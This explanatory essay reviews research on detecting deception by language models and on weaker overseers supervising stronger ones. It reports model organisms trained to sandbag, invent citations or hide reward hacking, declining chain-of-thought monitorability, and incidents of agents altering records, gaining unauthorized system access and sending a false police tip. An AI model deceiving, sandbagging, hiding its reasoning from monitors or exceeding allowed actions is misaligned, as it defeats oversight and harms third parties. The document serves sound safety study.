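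The form of the request also affects the bias. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models tended to judge statements truthful when asked for a simple verdict. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made smaller models, especially Mistral 7B, more likely to judge statements deceptive, but GPT-4o and a large version of Llama 3 still tended to judge them truthful. The paper suggests that models may be judging whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its author believes it. If so, a plausible lie would easily fool them.

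Models therefore don't seem to have one stable bias, whereas people roughly do. The same model could label most of a set of statements as lies or most of them as true, depending on how the user words the request.

### Do newer models do better?

Language models have shown little sign so far of getting better at detecting lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* cites a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard were about as accurate as people. Two years later, the average accuracy of four models was still close to that of people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better than the other three, which suggests that general ability may help a little. But GPT-4o was no more accurate than Llama 3, although it's better at most other tasks. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so a recent jump in accuracy is possible.

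Accuracy seems to depend more on the type of statement. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models such as GPT-4o reached nearly 80% accuracy on court testimony, but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Testimony often contains facts that an observer can compare with one another. But the labels in court datasets can come from the court's own decision, so a model may score well by believing the same people the court did.

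### Does training on labelled lies transfer?

Models trained to detect lies do much better than general models asked for their opinion. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 classifiers that judged human statements from their words alone. The classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues found that an algorithm trained on labelled statements detected lies in text more accurately than people did.

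Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts. The most reused datasets contain genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier can do well on them by recognizing where a review came from, without learning anything about lying. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and about a quarter inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from people's impressions. A classifier trained on those impressions learns what people find suspicious, including their mistakes.

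Testing a classifier on a different dataset from the one it learned from lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points on average. A different dataset may still contain the same kind of statement, such as another set of reviews, and changing the kind of lie can lower accuracy more. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which classifiers that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. Some clues that worked in one language also failed in another.

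Using a more powerful model didn't by itself improve lie detection. Large language models scored 1.2 points lower than simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, while smaller language models like BERT, which researchers usually train for the specific task, scored 3.5 points higher than the simple methods. Most of the large models had received only instructions, so training on lies from a particular setting seems to have helped more than general ability. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover later models.

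### Ability or evidence?

General ability explains few of the successes in these experiments. A trained logistic regression, which can't follow an argument, did at least as well as models that can write one. GPT-3 also misled people who were much more capable than it was. The best evidence that thinking helps comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that students who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort were best at resisting persuasion. But the questionnaire measures students' inclination to think more than their ability.

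Observers who spotted lies usually had something to compare the statement with. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the students began with questions they felt sure about, and the model had no track record yet. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it wasn't. On the last question, which they knew little about, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. The students were just as intelligent by then, but they no longer had knowledge of their own to test the argument against.

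Evidence helps only if the observer interprets it correctly. Gemini had the recordings of the cheating interviews and still classified most of the honest people as liars. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, accuracy on one set of cheating interviews ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. If about half of those interviewees were lying, as the researchers intended, a score of 30% means that the transcripts contained useful clues but the models interpreted them the wrong way round, since reversing every verdict would have given 70%.

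An observer's ability should matter most when there is plenty of evidence and little time. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. An observer who could read and understand it in seconds would have had a large advantage, but only because the answer was in the passage.

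## Do a model's reasoning and internal activity reveal its lies?

People judging a stranger can't see what the stranger is thinking, but researchers studying a language model can examine more than its answer. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record the numbers its network computes along the way.

The same access lets researchers test whether less capable liars are easier to catch. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran four lie detectors on 31 models. The models ranged in size from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

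### How the four detectors work

The first detector is a strong language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge. It read each conversation, including the sender's chain of thought, and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the sender had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a verdict of lying. The researchers removed the instructions that told the sender to lie so that the judge couldn't identify lies just by reading them.

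The second detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as lying from a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token. A basic probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*P*(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To find the weights, the researchers recorded each model's activity on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The probe scores a new reply by averaging over its tokens, excluding the chain of thought.

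The third detector applies a probe to the sender's internal activity as the sender answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The training examples included honest models, liars that confessed and liars that denied lying. Honest models and liars that deny lying both answer "no", so the probe must use some other difference to tell them apart.

The fourth asks the sender 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It measures how much more probability the sender gives "yes" than "no" on each question, and a classifier uses the 50 results to judge whether the sender lied. This relies on the idea that a model that has just lied will answer later questions slightly differently, even on other subjects.

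Of the four detectors, only the judge resembles the clever overseer that people usually assume would catch lies. The other three are simple classifiers fitted separately to each sender. They have almost no general ability, but they have access to evidence that the judge doesn't.

### Were weaker liars easier to catch?

Cooney and colleagues asked each model trivia questions, once with an instruction that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, which suggests that it knew the answer. They used 64 instructions to lie, including direct orders, pressure and roleplay, and half also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

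All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the models' general ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the models, with ability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Sender | Ability score | Judge | Probe on internal activity | Probe on "did you lie?" | Unrelated questions |
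|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The judge's results are the most relevant to the capability gap, because the judge was the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, throughout. It did worst against the weakest senders, but it should have done best against them if a wide gap made lies easy to detect. Its correlation of 0.71 was the highest of the four.

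Part of the reason is that some of the weaker models gave the judge less to read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B have the same ability score, but the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama and 0.85 on Qwen. Llama and three older Gemma models probably answered without writing out any reasoning, and the judge scored only between 0.52 and 0.60 on those Gemma models. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, could presumably recognize many of these models' trivia answers as wrong. But a wrong answer can be an honest mistake, and without a chain of thought the judge had little basis for telling mistakes from lies. The probe on internal activity scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on the same four models. It is a simple formula and the judge is far more intelligent, but the probe had better evidence.

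Even without these older models, the judge's accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the sender's ability, so missing reasoning doesn't explain the whole trend.

In Engels and colleagues' games of Mafia, by contrast, weaker deceivers were easier to beat on average. A mafioso has to keep a story consistent under questioning, which gives a weak model many chances to slip up. Giving a wrong answer to a trivia question takes almost no skill, so weak models had little opportunity to lie badly. The stronger models also weren't told to keep the lie out of their reasoning, and might have been harder for the judge to catch if they had tried to.

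### Why might weaker liars be harder to catch?

Some of the weaker models' supposed lies may have been honest mistakes. A model could guess the right answer under neutral instructions, then guess wrong when told to lie. A perfect detector would label the wrong answer honest, and the experiment would count this as a missed lie. If 10% of the supposed lies were honest mistakes, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 95%. Mistakes would have to make up 30% of the supposed lies to lower that to 85%, the judge's balanced accuracy on Qwen3 4B. That seems too many for luck alone, since lucky guesses are rare on trivia questions that aren't multiple choice.

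Weaker models may also have more muddled beliefs. A model told to play a character can adopt the character's view, and then its false answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the scenarios in MASK, a test of honesty, seemed like instructions they would get in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said no, while Gemma 3 27B was more likely to say yes.

Some models also give false accounts of their own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it, such as making up citations. It falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the misbehaviour, while two more capable Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. False confessions are a particular problem for a detector that asks the sender whether it lied.

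A third possibility is that more capable models have clearer internal representations of whether what they are saying is true. Cooney and colleagues regard their results as some evidence for this. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found that one internal sign of lying also appeared when a model with 1.5 billion parameters was merely uncertain. Lying and uncertainty were easier to separate in a model with 7 billion, although the tests used only a few dozen facts. Clearer representations could explain why the probes improved, but the judge never saw internal activity. The judge may instead have benefited from clearer writing, because a capable model told to lie is more likely to spell out the correct answer and its plan to give a different one.

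All three explanations concern the evidence that senders provide. The more capable models' lies differed more from their honest answers in ways that the detectors could observe, which raised the maximum accuracy that any observer could reach.

### Models trained to hide a belief

Safety researchers worry more about a model that picked up a hidden goal or belief in training and conceals it than about one that lies because it was instructed to. To study this kind of concealment, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can examine it.

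They trained models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, giving each model one of seven hidden behaviours. One model invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong, but only if they are in English. Others believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and act on this belief while denying it. When a user asks a model that believes they are a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether the user is male or female, it says it has no information about that.

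Three of the detectors did much worse on the organisms than on models that had been told to lie. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to hide | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

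The researchers fitted these detectors separately to each organism, so the drop isn't due to using a detector made for a different model. AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, which suggests that badly placed thresholds caused part of the failure. But even with better thresholds, these detectors would make many mistakes.

To find out whether the training was responsible, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the secret about the user's gender. On these lies, the first probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both apparently fail to detect this kind of lie whether or not a model has been trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its problem with the organisms does seem to come from the training.

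The judge was the most accurate detector on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the choice of test cases made its task easier. The researchers needed evidence that an organism was aware of its secret, so they discarded any reply whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of it. The judge read the same chains of thought, so it saw only cases where the organism had, in effect, written down the truth. Even so, it scored lower than the 0.97 and 0.95 it achieved when the two original Qwen models were told to lie. It would probably do worse still on a model that never mentioned its secret in its reasoning.

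Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors can contribute some evidence to a wider investigation of a model. But they think today's detectors fall far short of supporting confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is a 95% probability it doesn't think it has a certain goal.

All 13 organisms are about the same size, so the experiment can't show whether trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models.

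### How can anyone prove that a model is lying?

Testing a lie detector requires statements known to be lies. But someone who can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because researchers can only test detectors on lies that another method has already caught.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which an apparent lie can turn out to be something else. The first is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be somewhere in between, as it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player. To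 find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it, it is probably acting out of habit.

A model may also be roleplaying. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of the agent's posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like these, it often said an AI safety researcher had. Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience.

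Finally, an instruction can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it admit to being Gemini. When they gave it a MASK character instead, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen, but a researcher who compared this with its usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

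One way around these problems is to look for behaviour that only makes sense if the model has the belief. Cooney and colleagues gave their organisms new questions that didn't ask about the secret but where it was relevant. The organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The organisms that got maths wrong on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions, including ones disguised as job interview puzzles. These results are good evidence that the organisms had learned more than a fixed response to particular questions.

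Earlier model organisms look less convincing. One that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A detector may fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

Researchers trained one model organism, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden" objective, but no when asked whether it had a "secret" one. It also confessed to a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had given it. It is hard to tell whether a model like this is lying about its goals or has no consistent idea of what they are.

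A chain of thought that openly describes a plan to deceive is the clearest evidence available now, and Smith and colleagues accept it as a sound way to label lies by today's models. But any lie that the model doesn't write about would be labeled honest. A detector trained on these labels might learn to recognize talk about deception and miss a model that deceives people without mentioning it.

### Do probes recognize unfamiliar kinds of lie?

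A useful probe has to work on lies that differ from its training examples. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests this with lies that models tell for different reasons and about different subjects. On many of them, the accuracy of both probes and the unrelated-questions method was close to chance.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) looked into the reasons using the model Mistral Small. They trained several kinds of probe and tested them on four sets of lies. The table gives the AUROC of the simplest kind at two depths in the network, and the score of a new probe trained on half of the same set of lies.

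| What the model lied about | Probe at an early layer | Probe at a later layer | New probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| What it knew about the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Whether it had hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.14 is far worse than guessing and means that the probe usually rated honest replies as more suspicious than lies. The internal activity evidently contained useful information, but the probe's ratings were reversed, as were some language models' judgments of transcripts of cheating interviews.

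The near-perfect scores in the last column show that lies and honest replies within one set are easy to separate, but the new probe could have relied on some difference between them other than lying.

More sophisticated probes didn't solve the problem. One type, which can use interactions between pairs of numbers as well as the numbers themselves, had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the simplest type. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that what a probe can detect depends substantially on which lies it was trained on. More powerful analysis helped the probes little when they had learned the wrong clues, as was also true of people who judge recordings.

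Mistakes in the tests make all such results less certain. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers to the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, and it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. When the official answer is wrong, it is more doubtful that the model being tested knew the right answer and chose to give another, though its reply may still be a lie.

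They also tried to reproduce a well-known 2025 result in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. After they corrected an apparent error in the code that set the threshold, the probe caught only 73%.

### Training a model with a lie detector

Lie detectors could also help train models to be more honest. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its evaluators. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a probe checks each answer before an evaluator sees it. Flagged answers go to an expensive evaluator who can recognize lies. The rest go to a cheap evaluator, simulated to prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

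The probe was applied to conversations in which an assistant had sensitive information that mattered to the user. In one, an activist asks how her plans are going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. A cheerful answer that leaves out the leak counts as deceptive, even if everything in it is true. Deception here is therefore a broader category than lying.

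When the researchers set the detector to catch 99% of deceptive answers, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters deceived the user without detection in 34% of its answers after training, and one with 405 billion did so in 14%. The larger model's result comes from a single training run, but the decline with model size at high detection rates is statistically significant without it.

The detector must have missed a much larger share of the trained models' deceptive answers than of those used to set its threshold. If it had still caught 99% of them, no more than 1% of all answers could have been both deceptive and undetected. The deceptive answers in its dataset came from people and other models, and may not have resembled the trained models' answers. GPT-4o, which judged which answers were deceptive for the final count, may also have used a slightly different standard.

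Larger models ended up more honest under this method, as the fall from 34% to 14% shows, but better detection explains only part of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger models had lower rates of undetected deception even before the final stage of training, and that this seemed to matter about as much as what the models learned from the evaluators' preferences.

False alarms depended heavily on the detector's training data. When that data matched the conversations the detector checked, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest answers at a detection rate of 90%, except for the smallest models. A detector trained on MASK instead wrongly flagged more than 30% of honest answers from Qwen models. One trained on other models' answers wrongly flagged more than half of the honest answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at the highest detection rates.

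### Reasoning that is becoming less visible

A judge that reads the chain of thought is useful only if the model's important reasoning appears there, and so far it usually has. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read the chain of thought than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

AISI studies this as monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some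 are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute tested this with maths problems that models had to answer without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition maths student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

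In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already noticed that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, the observer has less evidence to judge it by, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. A model that needs several pages of reasoning to plan a deception will leave those pages for a judge to read, but one that can plan it without writing may leave only the final answer.

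OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that one factor that makes models better at unwritten reasoning is lower perplexity, which means that the model is better at predicting text after the first and largest stage of its training. Some changes to the design of the network also helped. On LessWrong, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly linked. This is worrying because developers want lower perplexity anyway, so reasoning could become less visible without anyone intending it.

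OpenAI also studied how well models can control what appears in their chain of thought when asked to, and the evidence has become less reassuring within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but control declined quickly with longer reasoning and with further training after the first stage. The November study found that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which is part of that further training, and with training on text written by other models. The results may differ because the studies looked at different models and kinds of training.

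AISI's tests also found that recent models have more control than earlier ones, although 凤凰网 reports that they still struggle to sustain that control over tens of thousands of words. The models in those tests were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

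If that is right, the judge's success with the most capable models may not last. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which wrote out their reasoning, and close to 0.5 on older models that probably didn't. A future model could be much more capable than any of these and still write out as little of its reasoning as the older ones did. Probes don't need written reasoning, but they are the detectors that lost most of their accuracy on models trained to hide a belief.

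## What does this mean for weaker overseers of stronger models?

If adults miss about half of the lies that children tell them, even though children are much less capable and lie poorly, people might seem to have no chance of catching the lies of a model that is more capable than they are.

People who only watch a sender differ very little in how well they detect lies, whatever their education or experience. If being cleverer barely improves an observer's accuracy, a weaker overseer shouldn't do much worse than a stronger one. This is a reason to doubt that success depends on the observer's ability minus the liar's, and so that poor detection becomes hopeless when the liar is the more capable of the two.

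Passive observers also have little accuracy to lose, because they are right only about 54% of the time. If a liar behaved exactly like an honest person, the observers' accuracy would fall only four percentage points, to chance. They could do worse than chance if liars seemed more honest than honest people, but even then the drop would come mostly from the liar's skill.

Stronger liars harm observers who ask questions much more than those who don't, because questioning works by getting liars to reveal something. In the earlier example based on detective stories, an ordinary adult's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50% when liars stopped revealing anything. The observer's ability also matters more when observers ask questions. In Mafia, where players question one another, weaker villagers lost more often.

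Weaker overseers may also not understand the statement they are judging, a problem adults rarely have with children. An adult knows what it means for a toy to break, but someone who can't follow a program has little basis for judging a model's claim that the program is safe.

Jones and colleagues found that false arguments are less persuasive when people are already confident of the truth. But this protects people only on subjects they know well. In the study's survey, people gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and correct. The share would be higher for easier questions, but people tend to ask AI about things they are unsure of.

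### What an overseer can do that a parent can't

A developer can ask 50 identical copies of a model the same question without any copy knowing what the others said. A parent can't do this with a child, who remembers being asked before. The developer can also record everything the model writes, measure its internal activity and change its behavior by training it.

Comparing copies of a model helps an overseer when lying requires the model to make up details. In a made-up example, two honest copies agree about a detail 95% of the time, and two lying copies agree 60% of the time because the same model often makes up the same thing. If half of the models are lying, checking one detail gives at most 67.5% accuracy. Checking ten independent details and flagging any model whose copies disagree at least twice gives 93%. The overseer only has to count disagreements, which takes very little ability.

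Comparing the answers of many copies of a model doesn't expose a lie that is just "no", because 50 copies can all say that. The developer can instead change one fact at a time, for example by telling half of the copies that nobody will check their work, and see whether the two groups answer differently. But a capable model may realize that both versions are tests.

Internal access doesn't require a clever observer either, although probes did poorly on models trained to hide a belief.

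Complete records are the overseer's most obvious advantage, but they help only if someone reads the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

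Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 0.1% of 9.2 million transcripts, people would still have 9,200 false alarms to read.

People can't read millions of transcripts, so Anthropic used a model. This seems reasonable for finding break-ins, because they leave technical traces. It's less reassuring for finding lies, since a reviewer from the same family of models may be convinced by the same excuses.

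### Can a weak teacher train a strong model to be honest?

A developer who can't detect a model's lies might still be able to train it not to lie, but people can reliably label only the answers they can check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model can learn more from a weak teacher than the teacher knows. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

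The student usually did better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 50%.

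*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the best-known case, in which a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident, even if it disagreed with its teacher. The gains were much smaller in predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots.

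These results are surprising because a student can match the labels better by imitating its teacher than by answering truthfully. If the teacher is right on 80% of the examples, a student that always gives the true answer matches 80% of the labels, while one that predicts the teacher's answers matches 100%. GPT-4 probably learned more of the truth because it already understood the tasks and GPT-2's mistakes were hard to predict. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be much easier for future models to imitate.

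A model could learn either to say what is true or to say what its overseers will believe. The two kinds of model would give different answers only to questions the overseers get wrong, and on those questions the overseers would prefer the model that misleads them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the method mathematically and finds that its main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. A student that trains too long on the teacher's labels overfits to them. For one kind of task, and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed improvement.

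### Errors where the teacher can't see them

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied what happens when a strong student model has a second goal that conflicts with the one its weak teacher is training it on. The teacher taught it to recognize which of two replies was less harmful. In some runs, the training also rewarded the student for harmful choices. In others, it taught the student to prefer helpful replies, which sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm.

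The second goal caused the student to make errors that it didn't make when it learned only from the teacher. Yang and colleagues defined a deception score as the share of these new errors that fell on cases the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 35 are on such cases, the score is 0.35. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it was at least 75% confident in the right answer.

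In the first set of experiments, which used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the scores were around or above 0.2. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers. Letting the weak model teach an intermediate one, which then taught the strongest, reduced the scores but didn't eliminate the problem.

The study doesn't show that the students were deceiving anyone. They were ranking pairs of replies, and the score measures only where they made errors. A simpler explanation is that an unsure teacher gives labels close to 50%, so the student learns those cases less firmly and a competing goal changes its answers on them first. A student could show this pattern without knowing anything about what its teacher knows.

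Yang and colleagues also considered whether the deception score might rise without any deception, because stronger students know more things their teachers don't. But the score grew faster than this extra knowledge, so the amount of extra knowledge alone doesn't explain the trend. They also tried training students only on the teacher's correct and confident labels, which didn't help. But these students had no practice with the cases their teacher found difficult, so they may still have learned those cases less firmly.

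The pattern is a problem for an overseer even without deception. A test of questions the overseer can answer would miss many of the new errors, and a larger share of them as the gap widened.

### One adviser or two

A weaker overseer can also ask a strong model for help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

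That model made mistakes, but the researchers hadn't told it to mislead anyone. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and people who were given its arguments did no better than those who worked alone. People may be able to work around an adviser's ordinary mistakes but not its deliberate arguments for a wrong answer.

Debate gives the judge a second adviser who argues for the opposite answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the system checked against the story. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, compared with 48% without it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without it.

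More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but in Wen and colleagues' reading task, a single model that became more persuasive made readers less accurate. Persuasiveness seems to help when an equally capable opponent has an incentive to expose bad arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as the judges. When a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, judges did better with debate than with the adviser on every task. Judges also did better with debate than with no adviser when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, the comparison between debate and no adviser gave mixed results.

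The festival visitors who questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 did little better than chance, so having two advisers to compare isn't enough. The much larger gains from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiment must come mainly from what the debaters say, particularly from quotations that a judge can trust without having read the story.

This suggests that debate will help least when the decisive evidence is too complicated for the judge to follow. An honest debater can point to the faulty step in a long proof, but the judge still has to see why it is faulty. However, the judge may not need much general ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have improved a strong model in some respect using feedback from small, specialized verifiers.

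Engels and colleagues also estimate much lower success rates at a 400-point gap for two other games, one about backdoors in code (10.0%) and one called Wargames (9.4%), than for debate. But a debate judge could do almost as well by guessing, so the comparison doesn't show that debate would work across such a gap.

### Will the first deceptive models give themselves away?

The hope behind the sordid stumble is that people who can't catch a very capable liar might still catch its less capable predecessors and fix the problem in time. They wouldn't need to catch most lies. If each clumsy deception has an independent 5% chance of being noticed, people have a 95% chance of noticing at least one out of 60.

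Some models deceive before they can do it perfectly, which has already provided some warnings. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy.

A clumsy false statement can still go unnoticed. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its task from Anthropic was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

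Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Claude also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. An attentive reader could have been suspicious without knowing anything about AI.

But nobody at the police department read the tip, because the department's system marked it as spam. Anthropic found it in its own records on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police about nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

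Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tests it considered lower-risk until last. Anthropic shut down the test on the day it found the tip. It had a complete record of what a fairly weak model had done, and the model apparently hadn't tried to hide it. These are about the easiest conditions an overseer can hope for, and the delay came from the order in which the company read its records.

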